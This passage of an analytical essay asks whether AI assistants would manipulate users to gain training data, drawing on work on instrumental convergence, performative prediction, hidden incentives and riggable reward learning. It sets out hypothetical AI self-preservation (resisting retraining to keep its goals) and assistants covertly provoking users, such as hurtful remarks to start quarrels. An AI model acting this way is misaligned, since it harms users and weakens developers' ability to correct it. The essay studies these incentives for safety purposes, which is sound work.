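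Skyrms lists the assumptions behind the proof, and training data can violate all of them. The information must be free, and getting it must not change what the agent wants to learn about. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. An assistant that started a quarrel to find out how a brother takes criticism would be making much the same mistake if its aim was to help that family. Finally, the agent must be certain that it will draw the right conclusions from what it learns and act on them. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions but then picks the worst option, and who therefore has good reason to stay ignorant.

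The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds some cases where free information seems to hurt. For example, someone who wants the suspense of a crime novel would be worse off learning who the villain is. The post also notes that the theorem requires the agent's basic desires to stay the same, which matters a great deal if learning means retraining. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports the received wisdom among Bayesians that such exceptions are only apparent and involve a hidden downside to learning. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that the theorem doesn't extend to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise for exact probabilities. So the theorem supports a general interest in information, but it can't show that a system should want any particular batch of training data.

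### Calculation without curiosity

None of this requires a system to be curious. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote If Anyone Builds It, argue that a system which only calculates could still make discoveries nobody could have foreseen, such as treasure under an odd patch of soil. It could look at past cases where idle investigation proved useful and learn which kinds of oddity are worth a look. It could then check strange noises every time, and discoloured soil only when this takes little effort.

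*A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a forum post, distinguishes between people's enjoyment of curiosity for its own sake, the drive to be curious that evolution gave them, and the behaviour that the drive produces. An AI that needs to understand the world needs the behaviour, but not the enjoyment or the drive.

A system that calculates also has a point at which it should stop gathering information. Suppose that instead of reading one message, the assistant can buy independent opinions about the brother, each costing 3 and right 80 per cent of the time. It must decide in advance how many to buy, and then follows the majority.

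| Opinions bought | Expected payoff | Payoff after costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 77 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 79.2 |
| 7 | 96.7 | 75.7 |

The assistant should buy three opinions, because two more would raise the payoff by 4.6 but cost 6. An even number of opinions allows ties and does no better than the odd number below it.

An AI may gather information for a long time before it stops, though. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend a million years and an entire galaxy testing recipes before settling on the best one for the rest of time. An agent may never stop if it has no better use for its resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep counting them, because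 each count slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. An instrumental interest in data is therefore limited by the resources needed to get them and by the other uses a system has for its time.

An AI with an instrumental interest in training data would also be selective, and it may want very different data from an AI trained to be curious. A learner with a novelty bonus would be drawn to family quarrels because they are rare. That rarity makes them less useful to an assistant that wants to give good advice, because it will seldom get to use what it learns. If users ask about quarrels 1,000 times a year, an improvement worth 10 units per question adds 10,000 units of value. If they ask about recipes a million times a year, an improvement worth only 1 unit per question adds a million. The assistant would do better to work on recipes, unless it valued an improvement in one answer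 about a quarrel more than 1,000 times as much as an improvement in one answer about a recipe.

Agents sometimes prefer to know less. Bostrom mentions agents that can rely on expert advice, and agents for which acquiring or storing knowledge takes more resources than it brings in. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

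### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Several philosophers doubt that arguments like Omohundro's can predict what an AI would do. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes what would be valuable for an agent to have from what it would be rational to pursue. He could achieve more of his aims if he were a billionaire, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Gallow asks what instrumental rationality alone would lead an agent to do if its desires were chosen at random from all possible desires. He uses a very weak standard for convergence, counting an act as convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than if it picked an option at random.

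Few of the usual candidates pass. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that allow more choices later, and keeping one's present desires. He finds no bias towards cognitive enhancement, the heading under which Bostrom discusses information. For example, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its mind first, because that would delay the milk.

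This is consistent with Good's theorem, which is about information that an agent can get without sacrificing anything. Gallow's random desires cover everything about how the world might turn out, so they can include a dislike of the time spent learning or of the learning itself. An agent with such desires may well have to make a sacrifice to get information that another agent could get without one.

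Gallow's result is evidence against the claim that almost any AI would want training data, but weaker evidence against the claim that a given assistant would. He treats desires as random for the sake of argument, and grants that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task. One can check whether better data would help with a task. It helps with giving advice on family quarrels but does very little for fetching milk. Premise 1 is therefore safer as a claim about systems with broad, open-ended tasks than about AI in general.

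In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a related distinction between the claim that certain means would help an agent achieve its goals and the claim that the agent is likely to pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an assistant could find training data useful and still give little weight to getting it, or refuse to get it in certain ways.

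Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than premise 1. Premise 1 requires only that an AI have some interest in data, so most of his criticism applies to premise 5, which concerns other considerations that may outweigh that interest. One example he discusses does come close to manipulation for data. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run medical trials on them. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that AI systems needn't follow a badly worded goal so literally. The refusal is good evidence that the model can recognise what is wrong with the plan,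 but much weaker evidence about what a system would do after long training to find cures, when the harm was less obvious than a tumour.

### What a reward teaches

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to doubt premise 1 even for systems with a curiosity objective, where it might seem true by definition. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust a model's parameters, strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. The resulting model need not represent the reward or aim at it. A model trained with a bonus for novelty could end up with habits that led to novelty during training, such as opening doors or asking follow-up questions, without having novelty as a goal.

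Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in environments with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests, which someone predicting its behaviour from its reward would not have expected.

The objection has two limits. It doesn't apply to the idealised knowledge-seeking agents, which choose each action by calculating how much knowledge it would bring, so their objective and their goal are the same. Novelty may also be harder to replace with a habit than keys are. Opening doors stops earning a novelty bonus once every room is familiar, but a model that can tell what is new keeps earning it. Long training in varied environments would therefore seem to favour something closer to a real interest in novelty, although no experiment with chests and keys could confirm this. Thorstad expects mismatches between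 reward and goal to become rarer in general as systems train on a broader range of situations.

If a reward for novelty needn't produce a taste for novelty, then that taste might also come from a reward for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random could develop its own instincts and desires about finding things out. Arbital notes that humans are a precedent. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but it produced creatures that enjoy learning for its own sake.

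Commenters on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* disagree about how likely powerful AI systems are to have curiosity drives. One expects these drives by default because they are an effective way to train AI. A system that learns from surprises gets useful practice even when its task gives it no reward. Another thinks curiosity will emerge only where it is useful. Animals need it because each generation has to start again. A kitten must learn to pounce by playing because it can't receive a copy of an adult cat's brain. A robot cat could start with the trained network of all the robot cats before it and share its experiences with all the others. The same commenter suggests that such a population could explore even if none of its members were curious. Each robot would commit to one theory of the world and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the shared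 network would learn from the results.

### Who benefits from the data

Shared networks raise a harder problem for premise 1. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before they release it, so nothing a user says will change them. If the model draws out a revealing conversation, the benefit of training on it goes to a later model rather than to the one that had the conversation.

The earlier model therefore has a reason to care only if its goal extends beyond the present conversation. If it wants people to get good advice, it may not care which model gives the advice. Bostrom points out that software agents can easily copy themselves or change bodies, so keeping one particular version running need not matter to them as long as something continues to pursue their goals. Omohundro also expects systems to create copies and proxies to promote their goals, but he thinks they will usually want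 to preserve themselves too, because they can be more certain of their own commitment to those goals than of anyone else's.

An example with invented figures suggests how much an assistant's reason to provoke conversations for training data depends on the share of them the developer uses. Suppose that training on 10,000 conversations about quarrels would raise a later model's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, and that the later model will answer 100,000 questions on the subject. It would then give 10,000 more correct answers, or one for each training conversation. Suppose also that provoking such a conversation reduces the accuracy of the assistant's advice in it from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, no better than a guess, for an average loss of 0.3 correct answers. An assistant that cares equally about its own advice and the later model's would gain one correct answer and lose 0.3 for each conversation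 it provokes if the developer trains on all of them, but would gain only 0.1 on average, for the same loss, if the developer trains on one in ten.

As of 2026, practice ranges from discarding what users reveal to training on it in a five-hour loop, as Cursor reportedly does. But even with Cursor's Composer, each version stays fixed until a newer one replaces it, so only the series of models learns continually. A system whose own parameters changed as it worked would have a more direct interest in training data, since it could expect to use what it learned itself.

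An assistant that keeps notes can benefit from a conversation without any training. If it writes down that the woman's brother hates surprises, it can use the fact the next time she asks for advice. The earlier calculation of what a message is worth applies directly to such an assistant. However, it has reason to want information about her, not training data. A conversation that would teach a model about families in general, but contains nothing the assistant could usefully write down, is no use to it unless it cares about later models.

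An assistant must also at least suspect that somebody will train on its conversations. Without that belief, it can't plan to use them to improve its successors, though training might still reinforce a habit of getting people to say more.

### When training changes goals

Training can change what a model wants as well as what it can do. Omohundro's chess robot would resist any attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. In his talk, Omohundro says that a self-improving system would benefit permanently from learning faster, but that a subtle change in its goals could do it permanent harm. He therefore expects systems to study themselves carefully before they modify anything.

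Good's theorem assumes stable desires, which matters here because retraining could change the assistant's goal. From the assistant's present point of view, a successor with different goals resembles Skyrms's compulsive loser, who learns everything correctly and then uses it badly. Suppose that retraining raises the value of the assistant's advice from 80 to 90 if its goal survives, and lowers it to 0 if the goal is lost. If the probability of losing the goal is p, the expected value after retraining is 90 × (1 − p), which exceeds 80 only if p is below 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If a successor without the goal would do no worse than guess, and so still give advice worth 50, the limit rises to 25 per cent.

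An assistant that saw a higher risk of retraining changing its goals would have reason to avoid retraining and to avoid producing data for it. But the developer usually decides whether to retrain. If retraining will happen anyway, the assistant can influence only the data used. It would then prefer data that teach a skill without changing its goals, or that reinforce those goals.

Provoking quarrels might be a poor way to get training data by this standard. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues makes a reply less likely if the user's next message shows what was wrong with it, so an angry response from the woman could teach the next model not to make remarks about people's brothers. An assistant that cared only about good advice would lose only a method, but one that valued provoking people for its own sake would have helped to train that value away.

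Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions to the claim that rational agents protect their goals. For example, an agent might adopt a new goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Southan, Ward and Semler reject the claim altogether in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to pursue any goal it has, because it pursued the old goal until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards. If they are right, a rational agent need not see retraining as a threat, and would have one less reason not to want better training data.

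In a forum discussion of their paper, one commenter replies that AI systems may well judge the whole future by their present values, whether or not rationality requires it. Humans do roughly this, and the commenter thinks current AI systems do so to some extent. The bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow describes also supports this view, though it is only a tendency among agents with random desires.

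If systems do protect their goals, later training is less able to remove the distinction between wanting data as an end and wanting it as a means. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what is worth knowing. That seems right if the drive is only a crude way of serving other goals. But a system that valued new data for their own sake would have the same reason to keep that value as the chess robot has to keep playing chess.

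## How a learner can gain by changing the people it learns from

According to premise 2, a system that seeks training data can do better by changing what people do than by taking them as they are. Researchers have built several formal models of learners that alter the source of their own data, and in all of them the learner can gain by doing so. Most of these learners gain because people become easier to predict, but the argument depends on a learner that gains because people do something it can learn from.

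### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Textbook supervised learning assumes that the examples come from the same source whatever the model does. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative. According to the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), they occur whenever a model makes predictions about people.

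Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model. Its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on an example Z. Because θ appears in both places, a learner can lower its risk in two ways. It can fit the data better, or it can move people towards data that are easier to fit.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic would apply if the assistant told users how likely they were to ring first after a family quarrel. Suppose that, without a forecast, half of them would ring first 70 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent. A forecast shifts a user's probability of ringing first by a quarter of the forecast's distance from 50 per cent, so a forecast of 90 per cent raises it by 10 points. The table gives the figures for the first group, and the second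 group's are the mirror image.

| Forecast | How often they then ring first | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

If the developer keeps retraining the assistant on what users actually did, its forecast climbs from 70 to 75 per cent and settles at about 76.7, where it matches their behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. But the forecast with the lowest error is 90 per cent, even though it misses by 10 points. The error is the randomness in people's behaviour, p(1 − p), where p is the actual rate of the behaviour, plus the square of the forecast's miss. Forecasting 90 per cent adds 0.01 for the miss but reduces the randomness from 0.179 to 0.16, so the total error falls to 0.17.

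Ordinary retraining therefore adapts the model to people without aiming to steer them. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and people don't react too sharply to small changes in the model. They also prove that, under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the best one. Without such conditions, retraining can do badly, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which it settles on the model with the highest performative risk. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data they induce. In the quarrel example, a developer who pursued that aim to the lowest error would end up with an assistant that exaggerates to influence people.

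### When training finds the shortcut

A learner can gain by changing the people it learns from even if its developer did not intend this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study changes in a learner's data caused by its own outputs. They call an incentive hidden if the learner would not pick up the rewarded behaviour however long it trained. An incentive to change people may stay hidden because the training procedure never connects an output with its later effects. A different procedure could reveal the incentive even if the developer measures performance in the same way.

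They tested this on two very small problems. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best honest prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error now but removes the error on the first number at the next step.

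The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises its present reward by half a point and lowers its next reward by a whole point. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only its present reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up present reward to improve its future circumstances, which is the behavior they wanted to detect.

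Learners trained by gradient descent alone, which adjusts parameters in small steps to reduce error, almost never took the shortcut in either problem. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often took the shortcut in both problems. This required no planning, because some learners happened to behave in ways that improved their later circumstances, so they scored well and the procedure copied them.

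A simple algorithm called Q-learning failed even without selection among learners, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs of the prisoner's dilemma. It usually repeated its last move, so it credited its present cooperation with rewards that its earlier cooperation had produced.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefits of each learner's actions go to the next one. This brought cooperation close to the level without population-based training, although cooperation was still as high as 20 per cent in populations of ten with selection after every step. Context swapping did not work well in their simulation of a recommender system, where only learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent exploited the shift.

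These learners gained easier targets rather than better training data, but selection could work similarly on data. Suppose a developer runs several versions of the assistant, retrains each on its own conversations and keeps the one that then performs best. A version that tends to upset people could be kept because its conversations were more useful for training, even if it had no goal concerning later models. If the developer instead trains every version on the pooled conversations, those from the version that upsets people help all versions equally, so it gains no advantage. Context swapping has a similar effect.

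### From message to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to look for such incentives before training anything. A causal influence diagram is a set of points connected by arrows, where each arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Some points stand for the system's decisions, some for its reward, and the rest for other features of the world. Applied to an assistant that seeks training data, the method gives this chain:

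message → what the user does → training data → quality of the next model → reward.

A system has a control incentive over something if influencing it is a way to increase the system's reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive over X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. The assistant can therefore have a control incentive over the user's behaviour, the data and the quality of the next model. It can't have one over the opinions the woman held of her brother before the chat began, even if changing them would be useful, because no arrow leads to them from the message.

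The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether the incentive exists, and how strong it is, depends on numbers the diagram leaves out. The method also requires designers to know what affects what. The diagram is more conclusive when an arrow is missing. Two arrows in this chain represent familiar conditions: the developer trains on the conversation, and the assistant cares about later models. If either condition fails, its arrow is missing and the assistant no longer has this incentive to influence users, although it may still influence them as a side effect of something else.

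An open question such as "Has your family ever fallen out over something small?" also works through this chain, because it changes what the user does and therefore changes the data. So a learner can have a control incentive over people's behaviour without having an incentive to manipulate them. Premise 2 is easy to satisfy because it too covers every way of getting people to do something they would not otherwise have done.

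### Cutting the chain

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) leaves the causal links in the world unchanged and trains the agent to ignore some of them. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm people by deliberately influencing. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under some default action.

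In an example with invented figures, the assistant's reward is the user's rating of its message, plus 10 points if she then talks about a quarrel. By default it chats about the birthday dinner, but it can instead ask openly about quarrels or make the remark about her brother. The remark gets her to talk about a quarrel only by changing what she believes about him.

| Message | Rating | Chance that she talks about a quarrel | Expected reward | Score if all her behaviour is delicate | Score if only her beliefs about her brother are delicate |
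| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 5 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Open question | 4 | 30% | 7.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Hurtful remark | 3 | 50% | 8.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

An ordinary agent makes the hurtful remark. If the designers treat everything she does as delicate, the agent just chats, because it gets no credit for anything a question might draw out. If they treat only her beliefs about her brother as delicate, it asks the question. A path-specific objective can therefore rule out the manipulation and still allow the question, but only if the designers have identified which of her beliefs or feelings the manipulation would act on. The agent that asks the question could still get her talking by making her feel lonely, because the designers did not treat her loneliness as delicate.

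Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way brings a reward of 1 and the short way brings 10, but a person is blocking the short way. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, unless the person ends up in the river by accident, in which case it takes the short way. By analogy, an assistant with such an objective would not upset a user to get her talking, but if it had upset her by mistake, it would use the conversation that followed.

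The method has several drawbacks. It lowers reward, from 10 to 1 in the ice cream example and from 8 to 7 in the table when only her beliefs are delicate. Designers also need a causal diagram of the situation and a way to observe the delicate part, which is difficult when it consists of someone's beliefs. Experiments generally can't establish an action's effect along one path over several time steps, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as a complicated ethical decision.

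Removing the incentive to change people doesn't guarantee that they stay as they were. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the simulated recommender from Krueger and colleagues. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, since even random recommendations caused some drift, and it lost little accuracy. It is safe only if the delicate part, here users' preferences, is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it seldom do much harm. Farquhar and colleagues admit that stability is hard to prove.

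### Influencing what the system learns to want

Some systems learn goals as well as skills from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such a system to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 to the child, and success as a doctor only 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

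Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can push it, on average, towards one goal or another. They call it uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's questions can reveal but not alter. Some processes are neither, because the agent can't push them on average but can still distort them. In one example, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent will want that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. It is still equally likely to want either colour to win, but it will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

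In simulations, agents with a riggable learning process behaved strangely. One knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided asking and went for the banker's money. This was worth 4.9 by its own half-and-half mixture of goals, but −0.1 by the goal it would have learned. Another knew that its mother would say "banker" but still walked over to hear it, because only an answer it had received would settle its goal. It scored 9.5, when going straight to the money would have scored 9.9.

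In both cases the agent already knew the answer, so the expected information gain from asking was zero. Agents like these have a reason other than learning to influence what people tell them. Omohundro's chess robot resists a new goal because it judges that goal by its present one. Armstrong and colleagues' agents instead judge the outcome by whatever goal they end up with, which gives them a reason to acquire one that is easy to achieve.

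The proposed remedy is to give the agent the goal it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal that would have been in an envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that reveals nothing about what would otherwise have been there. Designers must settle a great deal in advance for this to work, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

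### Predictable people and informative people

Stuart Russell, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, has also warned that recommender systems can gain by making users more predictable. Steven Byrnes argues in the forum post *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* that a system that only fills in missing text might do something similar. He imagines asking such a system to name a promising material for solar cells and then giving it articles about whatever it names. If articles on pyrite tend to be confusing and articles on hematite clear, it might answer "hematite" because it predicts that the text that follows will make more sense.

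A commenter pointed out that this would be a reasoning mistake. If "pyrite" is the likelier answer, it remains so even if a confusing article would follow. Byrnes agreed, but thought that a system relying on rough rules of thumb might still make the mistake. The commenter also argued that gradient descent would discourage a false prediction now, even if that prediction made later text easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues' results partly fit both views. Gradient descent alone almost never led to the shortcut, but a procedure that selected among learners often did.

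Rewarding a system for information gain would lead it to push people in a different direction than rewarding it for accurate prediction. A system rewarded for accurate prediction is penalized for all of the expected surprise, including the part that comes from what it hasn't yet learned about a person. A system rewarded for information gain is rewarded for that part, but not for the part that comes from unavoidable randomness.

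Suppose the assistant knows that the woman rings her brother first after 90 per cent of their quarrels, and that it can change her behaviour over the next ten quarrels. It might persuade her to ring first every time, or to toss a coin each time to decide. Or it might unsettle her so that she forms a new habit of ringing first either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, with equal probability.

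| Her behaviour over ten quarrels | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She carries on as before | 4.7 | 0 |
| She always rings first | 0 | 0 |
| She forms a new habit | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| She tosses a coin | 10 | 0 |

The predictor would make sure she always rings first, the learner would give her the new habit, and neither would have her toss a coin.

Whether an assistant gains by making people more predictable or more informative therefore depends partly on whether it is rewarded for low error or for reducing uncertainty. It also depends on whose behaviour the developer uses to measure error. If the developer tests the assistant on the same users it talks to, it can score better by making them predictable. Simplifying its users does nothing for its score if the test consists of fixed questions, or of conversations with people it will never meet.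 It then benefits from data that teach it something it can apply elsewhere, even if the users who supply them become harder to predict. So with such a test, even a system rewarded only for accuracy can have a reason to seek informative behaviour.

### Manipulation that still teaches something

Premise 2 has a difficulty that doesn't arise for a system that aims for predictability. To manipulate someone reliably, a system needs a good model of how they will react, but if its model is good, it will learn very little from their reaction. The argument that follows is an inference from the definition of information gain, not a result from the papers above.

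The expected information gain from a response cannot exceed the response's entropy. If the assistant is 99 per cent sure that a remark will make the woman angry, and the only alternative is that she stays calm, her reaction can provide at most 0.08 bits of information on average. If the assistant is 100 per cent sure, her reaction provides none, like the data that Orseau's agent might plant for itself.

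One reply is that the assistant learns from attempts whose outcome is uncertain. If it doesn't yet know whether a certain kind of remark gets most people to talk about a quarrel or hardly any, its first attempts will teach it something. After a few consistent results, it can expect to learn little more from repeating them, as with the question of whether the woman was conciliatory or proud. To keep learning, it would have to move on to remarks or people it doesn't yet understand.

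These early attempts could still count as manipulation, because the assistant would be covertly provoking people to get a reaction, even if it didn't know which reaction to expect. But they would be closer to careless experiments than to skilled manipulation. Many would fail, and some would drive users away. This reply therefore supports premise 2 but makes premise 4 harder to defend, because such unreliable manipulation may work no better than asking people directly.

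Another reply is that the useful data come from what the person does after the manipulation has worked. The assistant needs to predict that she will talk about the quarrel, but not what she will say. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that she will bring it up, and that if she does, 64 different accounts of what happened seem equally likely. Whether she brings it up has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, while her account adds an average of 5.7 bits (6 bits if she gives one, multiplied by the 95 per cent chance that she does). So the assistant can manipulate her reliably and still have a lot to learn from what she says, provided that its uncertainty reflects ignorance about families and isn't just noise.

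This second reply seems to answer the difficulty, though not for every system. As the assistant's model of people improves, it will also be able to predict more of the account, and the 6 bits will shrink. The reason to provoke any one kind of conversation should therefore be strongest in a system that understands people well enough to start the conversation but not well enough to predict how it will go. A more capable system would need people to do things that were new even to it. This limit doesn't apply to a system that benefits when people are predictable, because a better model of people helps it both steer them and predict what they do.

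The same calculation applies to honest questions. If the assistant had asked the woman about the quarrel, it could have learned just as much from her account. The second reply therefore shows that manipulation can produce informative data, but not that it produces more than asking does.

### Predicting without steering

Some researchers would prefer to build a system with no incentive to influence anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Its two components are a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which combines these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. The inference machine keeps no memory from one question to the next.

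The main safeguard against steering is that the world model implies a single correct probability for every question, and giving that probability scores best on the training objective. A fully trained system therefore could not choose an answer for its effects. Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. An election forecast made this way would leave out its own effect, so the system could not gain from a self-fulfilling prophecy.

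In the example of the quarrel forecasts, such a system would predict that the first group of users ring first 70 per cent of the time, as they do when they hear no forecast. This answer does not exploit the system's influence on them, but it is wrong about anyone who hears it, because they then ring first 75 per cent of the time. Its average error is 0.190, the highest in the table. The stable answer of 76.7 per cent would be more useful to users who want to know what will happen now that they have heard the forecast.

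Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. A real neural network only approximates the optimum, so the guarantee of a single answer is also approximate. Their short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a safety filter, which gives weaker assurances than training a new system from scratch. People could misuse the system to write propaganda, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers.

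In a post that predates the proposal, Byrnes writes that he thinks it fairly easy to keep a powerful predictor from discovering by experience that its outputs affect its later inputs, for example by fixing the training data in advance. He thinks it would be much harder to stop one that knows a lot about the world from working this out by reasoning. Scientist AI has no built-in awareness of its own situation, but a good enough theory of the world would presumably include AI systems and the people who consult them.

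The design also leaves open who will collect the data. Bengio and colleagues say its predictions can be used to design experiments, which would make agents trained by reinforcement learning unnecessary for scientific discovery. If somebody asks which message to a user would reveal most about family quarrels, the correct answer might be a hurtful remark. The system would have no goal of sending it, but a program that automatically ran the most informative experiment would send it. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system estimate the probability that an answer causes harm and block the answer if that probability exceeds a threshold. Whether that would stop the remark depends on whether the people who set the threshold count a family quarrel as harm.

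## Whether people are a source of data worth the trouble

A system that could gain by changing what people do might still have better options. Premise 3 requires that people supply data worth having and that the system can't get these data more easily elsewhere. The alternatives have improved a lot since 2025. Some models now write their own exercises, check the answers and train on the results, and in maths and coding this can work better than training on problems that people chose. Training on subjects such as what people want and how they treat one another still uses human data at some stage.

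### The supply of human text

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people had already written, and the supply is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the public stock of human text worth training on is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of 2024 continue, developers will be training on all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they overtrain their models, which means using more text than is efficient for the models' size. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that this had already happened (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*), which would fit the forecast only if developers were overtraining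 heavily.

The estimate covers public text, so it leaves out what people write to chat assistants. If 200 million people each wrote 500 tokens a day to an assistant, they would produce 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year, and would match the whole public stock in a little over eight years. Much of that text would be repetitive, but a developer short of text has an obvious reason to want it.

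The easiest way to get more conversations is to let people talk, so a general shortage of text gives a system no reason to provoke anyone. The argument for manipulation requires a shortage of some particular kind of text that people don't produce enough of when left alone, such as candid accounts of family quarrels.

Villalobos and colleagues suggest getting around the shortage by generating synthetic data, transferring what models learn in subjects where data are plentiful, and getting more out of each example. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, proposed another way in their 2025 essay on the "era of experience". They expect agents to learn mainly from interaction, including interaction with people, and much less from what people have written. Such an agent might depend on people more than today's models do, because it would learn from how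 they respond to it, or less, because it could also learn without them, for example by checking whether a program runs or crashes.

### What a model can't generate for itself

A model can write conversations about family quarrels as fast as its computers allow. But if each model in a series trains only on the output of the one before, rare cases tend to disappear. A team led by Ilia Shumailov called this model collapse. kube-dojo's online chapter *The Data Exhaustion Limit* describes it as the loss of a distribution's tails.

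A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one human conversation in 1,000 is about a quarrel over an inheritance, and each model imitates its training data perfectly. Each model generates 1,000 conversations, and the next model trains only on those. The probability that none of the first model's conversations is about such a quarrel is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none is, no later model will bring the subject up. The probability that the subject has vanished rises to about 53 per cent after two rounds and 84 per cent after ten.

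Developers can guard against model collapse by letting data accumulate. If they keep the original human conversations and add the generated ones, the inheritance quarrels stay in the training set however many rounds follow. Developers can also keep only the generated examples that pass some check, which is easiest when a computer can do the checking. Filtering invented quarrels requires a person or program that can judge whether they resemble real ones. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to keep old human data, but it doesn't show that a system needs new human data.

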